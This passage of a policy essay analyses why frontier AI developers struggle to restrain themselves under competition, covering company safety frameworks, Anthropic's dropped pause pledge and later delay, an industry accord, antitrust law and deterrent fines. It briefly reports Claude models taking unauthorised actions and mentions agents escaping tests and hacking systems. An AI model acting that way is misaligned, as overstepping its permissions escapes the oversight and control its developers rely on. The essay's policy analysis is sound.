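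The reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. A terrorist who wants help with a virus needs only one unguarded model, so once a rival has released one, guarding a second model of the same ability prevents little. But a model that acts on its own is dangerous wherever it runs. If a rival's agents escape from a test, OpenAI's agents are no safer, so weakening the controls on them adds a second hazard.

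The promise to stay stricter than the rival also lets the least careful developer set the level of safeguards for every company with a similar clause. Suppose two companies have safeguards of strength 10 and a third releases a comparable model with safeguards of strength 4. Each of the first two may then lower its safeguards to just above 4. OpenAI's requirement that the overall risk must not meaningfully rise should limit how far it lowers them, but OpenAI itself judges whether the risk has risen.

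In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It said this was because the protections would make society safer only if all relevant developers applied them.

In the same month Google abandoned a promise outright. Its 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. The 2025 principles list no forbidden uses, but commit Google to human oversight, due diligence and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In an accompanying post, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies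 should lead. OpenAI would have to confirm a rival's release before using its clause, whereas Google's change would stand even if every other developer refused to work on weapons.

### What became of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made the strongest promise of the group. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model in training became capable enough to need stronger security than the company had, Anthropic promised to "pause training until" that security was in place.

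Even this pledge had an exception in a footnote. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because the risk Anthropic itself added would be small by comparison. If it did so, it would also acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced the pledge. The company now separates what it will do itself from the more demanding measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It writes of these industry-wide measures in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It describes the problem much as Askell and colleagues did in 2019. If one developer paused while others went ahead, those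 with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the pledge because of what rivals might do, before any of them had done it.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" a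 pause but doesn't promise one.

| What the company knows about its rivals | OpenAI's promise (April 2025) | Anthropic's promise (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| All have strong safeguards | Keep its full safeguards | Delay until its own are as good |
| One has released a comparable model without them | May relax its safeguards, but must stay stricter than that rival | No promise to delay |
| It can't tell | Keep its full safeguards | No promise to delay |
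| None is close behind | Keep its full safeguards | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |

The two companies' commitments differ most when they can't tell what their rivals are doing, as is usual in this industry. OpenAI has to "rigorously confirm" that a rival has been careless before it may relax its commitments. At least as written, this clause resembles the strategy that sustained restraint in the repeated game between A and B. Anthropic must delay only if it finds strong evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind, so it is free to proceed until someone produces that evidence.

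Anthropic's new policy added commitments that the old one lacked. The company now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it publicly grades itself against a published list of safety goals. If it relies heavily on a comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, its board must explicitly approve the report. In some cases an outside reviewer must also comment on the report. These promises may be easier for outsiders to check than the old pledge, but they require the company to explain a decision to proceed, whereas the old pledge could require it to stop.

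In its safety framework, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of any model that reached the "critical" level of danger until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that its model Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI had expected to update the 2025 framework before any model got that far, but it was still rewriting it eleven days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 3 September the company released Astra, which it rated critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

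Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether those protections were adequate, and the framework leaves that judgment to OpenAI. The chief executive or a delegate decides, with or without recommendations from an internal advisory group, and the board can reverse the decision. Still, the written threshold led to a public warning, a partial pause and stronger protections, all within four weeks and at some commercial cost. A company without such a threshold could have released the model in August without a public warning.

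### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

The best evidence that a developer will hold back on its own is a delay Anthropic announced nine months after it withdrew its pledge. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic wants the time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No accident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

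The company also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse, which postponed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior research leaders. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research aimed at improving later ones.

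Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. He adds that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Against those rivals, six weeks would be between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. But a late start to pretraining doesn't stop the company from refining and selling the models it already has. How far the delay sets the company back also depends on what rivals do in the meantime, and OpenAI had spent part of the autumn dealing with safety problems of its own.

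The setback from the 14-day wait is easier to bound. Suppose a new model doubles the pace of research. During the wait, the company does 14 days' work at the old pace instead of 28. It needs seven days at the new pace to catch up, so the wait sets it back by a week. However fast the new model is, the setback can't exceed 14 days for each such model. That is a real but modest sacrifice for a company that releases models every few months. In Gan's model, a lone developer achieved 27 percent of the common rule's benefit, but only by nearly halting its capability research for years.

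Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay is a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause after a statement that public. Anthropic has also made such claims easier to test. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed the company in September to embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, and the evaluators have since begun work.

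Anthropic adopted all of these measures voluntarily and can end them at will. Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment that may grow longer, but the company could also shorten it. He hopes to formalise the steps over time. An earlier pause was slightly firmer. When Anthropic suspended some training after its Claude models took unauthorised actions, it reassigned several teams and required each to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic still chose those criteria itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the pauses at both companies but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

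The old pledge would have left Anthropic less choice. Some weeks before announcing the delay, the company said that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet a threshold in its policy. At a similar threshold, the 2025 policy required security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the model. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends security of about that standard to the industry, but for itself it promises ambitious security research projects, closer monitoring of its own development work and systematic alignment tests. Better security is one of the reasons for the November delay, so Anthropic is working towards what it once required of itself, but it now decides how much security is enough before training starts.

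Amodei goes further and claims that steps like these spread to other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that some recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but OpenAI's own framework lends his account some support. In footnotes, OpenAI says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and credits Meta's framework with informing its criteria for which dangers to track.

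The practices that spread this way are mostly documents and procedures, which take little time. Companies have a poorer record on restraint that requires a larger sacrifice. The day before Amodei announced the 14-day delay, Google DeepMind credited the latest advance in its Gemini models to AI's help in improving AI, the kind of progress the delay is meant to slow. Amodei doesn't rely on imitation alone, and he asks Congress for a law in the same essay.

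### How far corporate structure can bind a company

If promises are easy to reverse, a company might change who has the power to reverse them. Anthropic has gone further than most in doing this. Its October 2026 prospectus describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board and whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock. The seven co-founders, through a company they own, hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Public stockholders get almost no control. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote.

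This structure protects cautious managers from impatient owners. In the game between A and B, a company that kept to its standards lost 3, and some managers might be willing to give up 4. In an ordinary company, stockholders who disagreed could vote in a board that would replace those managers, but Anthropic's stockholders can't. They can still sell their shares or decline to buy new ones, and a company that has committed to buying so much computing power can't ignore that for long. The structure also doesn't stop customers from leaving for a faster rival.

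A governance structure also doesn't determine what the people in control decide. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, the board approves them, and the company consults the trust. The same rule was in force when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, which was its most important safety promise. The trustees may well have found the argument about rivals convincing. If so, they acted as trustees should, but the episode still shows that independent oversight doesn't make a promise permanent.

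The trust has gained some powers since then. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the company needs its consent to the choice of reviewers. It must also approve any report in which Anthropic relies heavily on the risks its rivals pose. That last power matters most under competition, because people with no stock in the company must sign off before Anthropic can proceed on the argument that "others are doing it anyway." But the board can amend the policy that requires this approval, and it only has to consult the trust first.

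The arrangement can also change. The trust's power to elect directors has no end date, but the company's rules allow it to be amended. The founders lose control if the number of them in their holding company stays below three for 90 days. Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit against its public purpose would remain if both of these controls ended, but under Delaware law only stockholders with a sizeable holding can sue to enforce it. A patient in a hospital hacked by an AI agent, for example, could not sue the company under that duty.

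Founder control protects whatever the founders want. Mark Zuckerberg has controlled Meta for years through shares with extra votes, and he can use that control to slow AI development or speed it up.

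## Joint pledges between rivals, and the limits antitrust law sets

Founders and trustees can bind only their own company. If restraint fails because rivals don't share it, the companies could agree to restrain themselves together. But in the game between A and B, signing an agreement doesn't change the payoffs, so it helps only if breaking it brings a penalty or each company can see what the other does.

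### From a petition to a standards body

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks this was clearly because no company could be confident that the others would follow.

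In their petition of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", the employees made a more modest request. They asked the US government only to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included senior executives, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, Axios reported. By 4 August the petition had more than 1,300 signatures. Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed it and called for mandatory rules (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

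The signatories did not commit their employers to anything. But many of them would have to carry out a slowdown, and they turned to the government instead of asking their companies to agree on one among themselves.

In an essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic had already described how a joint pause might work. It wanted well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on each other. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

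The standards body that Demis Hassabis has proposed would be less ambitious. In a July essay, he wrote that it would test the most powerful systems before release and get most of its money from the industry. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

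By late September the project had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and was meant to launch by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays reports that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They then planned to go ahead without that oversight. The reports did not specify the body's enforcement powers.

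That is a large departure from the model. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them from the business, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. A purely private authority could publish an excellent standard for the network test, but a developer that ignored it might lose only a certificate.

Some rivals oppose the proposed standards body. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against it, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). The head of Cohere accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and asked whose interests the rules would protect. Cohere had the lowest-scoring safety framework in Stelling and colleagues' study, so it has its own reasons to dislike demanding standards. Still, the largest companies would write the tests,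 and a test that Google can easily afford may be a serious expense for a smaller company.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

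The accord calls for four layers of control at each company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and how well they are aligned, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
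3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The third layer, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), has the auditor assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". This wording limits what an audit can achieve, because the company decides what it intends. If its rule is to start the network test before release and finish it afterwards, the auditor could find that the control is operating as intended.

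Besides lacking penalties, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). It also had no deadlines until the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December with the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

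The auditors may therefore arrive a month before there are any standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. The promise about the board is even looser, because each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered. There is a good case for that view. The first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing, which is very fast compared with legislation. Because five competing developers accepted the same text, none lost ground to the others by signing. A company that keeps its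 word will also now have an internal team checking its controls, which addresses the lack of internal audit that Stelling and colleagues found in many developers' frameworks.

Critics doubt that checking is enough. Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Bogen thinks they need standards of measurement, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix what the checks find, and a clear division of responsibilities. The accord divides responsibilities and includes a promise to fix problems. But under the four layers, the auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and nobody outside the company can compel the repair. Rubio-Licht argues that a company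 whose model fails should have to make it safe or keep it off the market.

People involved in the accord disagreed about how much it had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". In a poll taken shortly before the signing, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

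Cato's reading is reasonable if the alternative is no agreement, but the critics have the better argument about competition. Signing does not change what A gains by crossing, B never sees the audit and so learns nothing from it, and Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race.

### What rivals may lawfully agree

A tougher agreement might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification because they are so likely to be harmful.

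The companies in the network-test example could agree on a technical standard for the test. If each still decides for itself when to release, a court would ordinarily apply the rule of reason. If they instead agree that neither will release until both have finished, customers would wait longer for new models because of the agreement. A court might see that as an unlawful limit on output, even though the testing takes six weeks in both cases.

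*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes the antitrust risk of several kinds of cooperation. Together with Felstead's later article on pauses, it suggests roughly this scale of risk, though the details of any real agreement could change its risk.

| What the companies do | Probable position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
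| They develop safety tests or technical standards together | Rule of reason |
| They share information about cyber threats | Exempt under a 2015 law on cybersecurity |
| They share other safety research or reports of incidents | Probably the rule of reason; the 2015 exemption may not apply |
| Each contracts with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
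| They agree to pause together | Serious risk of automatic illegality |
| Each pauses because a statute requires it | Lawful, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett raises the hardest cases. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. The developers would investigate the danger and resume work once they had met agreed safety thresholds. To work well, the scheme needs firm commitments, notice to rivals, verification and consequences for cheating. Felstead observes that these features would also prove to a court that an agreement exists. Companies would face less legal risk with a vague understanding, but they could not rely on it.

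Good intentions may not protect a joint pledge from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers who defended a pledge by saying that competition made them careless would be making much the same argument.

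AI developers might reply that their case is different because a catastrophe would harm people who never bought the product. The Supreme Court has also made exceptions to its automatic bans on some agreements between competitors. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), it weighed the effects of a limit on televised college football because a league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things, but it still struck the limit down. Developers would find that exception hard to use because they can make their products without agreeing on anything.

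Uncertainty about antitrust law can deter companies from cooperating in ways a court would have allowed. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses. If a court found that an agreed delay had cost ten million subscribers $20 each, the companies would owe $600 million. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain this limit. Tests of unreleased models would be more useful, because the developer could still change its plans.

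The present administration seems unlikely to sue over the accord. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, helps lead the task force that oversees it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). But state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even if the federal agencies don't.

### The subscribers' lawsuit and the case for an exemption

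On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Six days earlier, Amodei had called for a slower pace, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis had supported him.

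To win under Section 1, the subscribers would have to prove an agreement. Executives who make similar speeches may just share an opinion, and a company that slows down for its own reasons hasn't agreed to anything. But three of the defendants were also holding talks about common standards, and the subscribers could look there for more evidence. The accord, which came 11 days after the suit, covers controls and audits but doesn't limit any company's pace. Leaving out that limit avoids the greatest antitrust risk, but it also omits the restraint that would most affect a race.

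Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver, but Altman said that OpenAI needed neither new legislation nor an exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both can be right because they have different measures in mind. OpenAI can admit embedded evaluators, as Altman has promised, without consulting anyone. Amodei also wants the leading companies to adopt common limits on the rate of progress, which would require an agreement about output. OpenAI's own later proposal for agreed limits on capability raises the same difficulty.

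Felstead argues that the law should change because antitrust fears discourage the cooperation that could do most to reduce the danger. One option is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which places qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits successful plaintiffs to their actual losses, but excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could amend it to cover pauses that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, provided the process was open to review and had a time limit. It could also extend the exemption for cyber threats to other dangers from AI.

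The agencies could act sooner by issuing new guidelines that explain when an agreed pause would come under the rule of reason. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and by June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into replacing them. New guidelines would not bind private plaintiffs, so they would reduce the risk of a suit without removing it.

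Felstead himself opposes a general exemption. Only a few companies can build frontier models, and an agreement that delays a dangerous product also protects sales of existing products. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which purpose the companies had. A broad exemption would also protect the kind of arrangement Cohere fears, in which the leading companies write rules that keep others out. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who answered the question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

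The last row of the table offers a simpler solution. If Congress required every developer to stop at a given danger threshold, none would need its rivals' agreement, and a company that stopped would be obeying the law. Felstead calls this the cleanest answer and the least likely in the near term. A legal floor could therefore assure each company that its rivals would stop too, which the companies may not be able to promise each other lawfully.

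### Two industries that policed themselves

Other industries have tried joint self-regulation for much longer. The American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution and safety. During the 1990s the association neither required outside checks of their compliance nor punished those who fell short.

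King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of companies inside and outside the programme. They found that members improved no faster than non-members, and concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. The comparison would understate the programme's effect if it raised expectations for the whole industry, since non-members might then have improved too, but signing the pledge still did not set a company apart.

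American nuclear operators had a better experience. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends experienced engineers, some of them from other companies, to inspect each plant. It grades the plants and shares the grades at a meeting of the chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. Insurers also consider the grades when setting premiums.

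Even that pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, as Joseph Rees recounts in his history *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner acted only after the shutdown, when INPO took its complaints to the board and the company's top executives left.

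Chemical companies also had a regulator, so having one does not explain the whole difference. The Environmental Protection Agency could punish them for illegal pollution, but it did not enforce the codes of Responsible Care, which went beyond the law. INPO's inspectors looked for the same kinds of failure that could lead the commission to close a plant, so an operator had good reason to listen to them first.

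Nuclear operators also had much less to gain from carelessness. In INPO's early years, most American utilities sold electricity in their own territories at prices that regulators approved, so a careful operator could not lose customers to a careless one. One more serious accident might also have closed every plant in the country. Chemical companies, by contrast, competed for customers, as AI developers do. Two cases are too few to show how much of INPO's success came from the regulator and how much from the lack of competition. But if competition matters as much as it does in the race models, an AI version of INPO would need stronger penalties than the original to work as well.

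The accord resembles INPO in bringing in outside inspectors and involving the most senior people at each company, but its lack of sanctions is closer to Responsible Care. The signatories could borrow more from INPO without waiting for Congress. At the regular meetings they have promised to hold, each could show the others its auditor's findings, with commercial secrets removed to reduce the antitrust risk. Each would then know whether its rivals were keeping their word, which restraint in the repeated game requires. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could stop a reactor, but the signatories can't give one another a similar power to stop a release.

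## When a legal penalty outweighs the gain from a breach

The companies that signed the White House accord can't fine one another, but a legislature can empower an authority to fine all of them. In the game between A and B, let *E* be the expected penalty for crossing the line. A company that crosses the line now earns *E* less than before, while a company that holds it earns the same.

| | B holds the line | B crosses |
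|---|---|---|
| **A holds the line** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns −2, B earns 8 − *E* |
| **A crosses** | A earns 8 − *E*, B earns −2 | A earns 1 − *E*, B earns 1 − *E* |

If A's managers expect B to hold the line, holding is better for A when 5 > 8 − *E*. If they expect B to cross, holding is better when −2 > 1 − *E*. Both conditions simplify to *E* > 3. Above that value, each company's best choice is to hold the line whatever the other does. Restraint then no longer depends, as it did in the repeated game, on each company being able to see what its rival did and expecting to meet it again.

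Both companies then earn 5 instead of 1. If they behave as the table predicts, neither pays the fine. Each company would be better off with the law even if it had to help pay for enforcement, as long as its share was less than 4.

With a fine of 4, the detection rate (the chance that an authority finds and punishes a breach) must be above 75 percent, since 0.75 × 4 equals the gain of 3. With a fine of 6, the rate must be above 50 percent, and with a fine of 30, above 10 percent. In general, the fine must exceed the gain divided by the detection rate. Confiscating only the extra profit from a breach is therefore not enough. If the authority catches half of all breaches, companies that commit them still keep half of that profit on average.

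### Why companies may want to be bound

In 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law to limit children's work. That September, the magazine Once a Week reported that two thousand boys in the trade had started work between the ages of six and ten. They began at six in the morning by lighting fires and sweeping out the stoves, which were small rooms as hot as an oven. The firms deplored these conditions but wrote that "it would not be possible to prevent them by any scheme of agreement" between manufacturers.

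Karl Marx quoted the petition in *Capital* (1867) as evidence that competition prevented employers from limiting children's hours voluntarily. A pamphlet in NZETC's *The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout* similarly describes respectable employers asking Parliament to protect them from unscrupulous competitors. But *Once a Week* said the owners instead wanted the law's help in controlling their own workmen. Adult potters often hired the boys themselves, so an agreement between owners could have failed even without pressure from rivals. The petition is good evidence that employers sometimes ask for a law because they can't solve a problem by agreement, but weaker evidence that competition was the obstacle. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to potteries in 1864.

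*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), begins with a clearer example. After Ted Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a serious head injury from a hockey stick, *Newsweek* asked why players still didn't wear helmets. Many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player said it was foolish to play without a helmet, but he did so because the others did. "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them," he said. Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anyone said, but Schelling notes that television viewers in Boston knew he didn't.

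The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979, but let those already under contract sign a waiver. The rule ended the disadvantage for newcomers at once, but because of the waivers it took 18 years to reach everyone, until the last player without a helmet retired in 1997.

A helmet rule is unusually easy to enforce, since any referee can see a bare head. It also protects the players it binds. A law would likewise protect A and B, because part of the harm from crossing the line falls on them. If outsiders suffered all of it, A and B would each earn 5 whether both held the line or both crossed, so neither would gain from a law, even though the public would need one most in that case. Crossing would also be worth 5 more than holding, whatever the rival did, so the expected penalty would have to exceed 5 instead of 3 to deter it.

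Schelling also shows that a rule can benefit those it binds without binding everyone. He uses *k* for the smallest number of people who would be better off cooperating, even if nobody else did, than if nobody cooperated. In the game between A and B, *k* is two, so the law has to cover both. In a larger group, *k* may be smaller than the whole group, although those who don't cooperate do better still. But in Schelling's example of whaling, enough ships hunting without limit can make restraint worthless to the rest.

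### What current fines could deter

To compare the penalties in current law, take an imaginary developer with annual turnover of $30 billion. It would gain $300 million in profit by releasing a model before finishing the network test.

*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. The better-known ceiling of 7 percent, or €35 million, applies to practices that the Act bans (Eduverse, *Remedies and penalties*). Skipping a safety test is not one of those practices, so a frontier developer that skipped one would face the 3 percent limit.

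California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's penalties take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026).

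| Law | Maximum fine for the imaginary developer | Detection rate at which it outweighs a $300 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | $900 million | Above 33.3 percent |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | $2.1 billion | Above 14.3 percent |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No rate is high enough |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | No rate is high enough |

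The developer takes in $1 million every 18 minutes. Even if both states caught every breach, California would have to prove 301 separate violations, and New York 101, for the fines to outweigh the gain. California's law concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Its maximum fine of $1 million is a thousandth of that property damage threshold.

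Both states considered larger fines. California cut its maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that New York originally set $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. None of these fines would have deterred the imaginary developer either. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that SB 1047 capped the penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $2 billion to compute, the caps would have been $200 million and $600 million. The first fine would still have been less than the gain, but the second would have outweighed it at a detection rate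 above 50 percent.

The state laws are more effective against smaller breaches. They mainly require developers to publish documents, report incidents and follow their own frameworks. A developer that saves $50,000 by not preparing a report has little reason to risk a $1 million fine, even if the state catches only one such breach in ten. A public finding that it broke its own safety rules could also drive customers away. The fines fail to deter breaches when following the framework would delay a valuable release, which is when competition puts the most pressure on the developer.

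The Commission could fine a developer less than the European maximum. It must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and it must set a fine in proportion to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. If the imaginary developer expected to pay a third of the maximum, the fine would be $300 million, no more than its gain even if detection were certain. National authorities setting fines under the Act may consider how much the offender gained. Article 101 doesn't list that factor for general-purpose models, although it does require fines to be "dissuasive". Neither European ceiling would outweigh the gain from a lead worth $3 billion.

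### How the calculation can fail

A fine can make a breach seem more acceptable. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled, and stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later. There was no such change at the other four centres. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt some obligation to the staff, but came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

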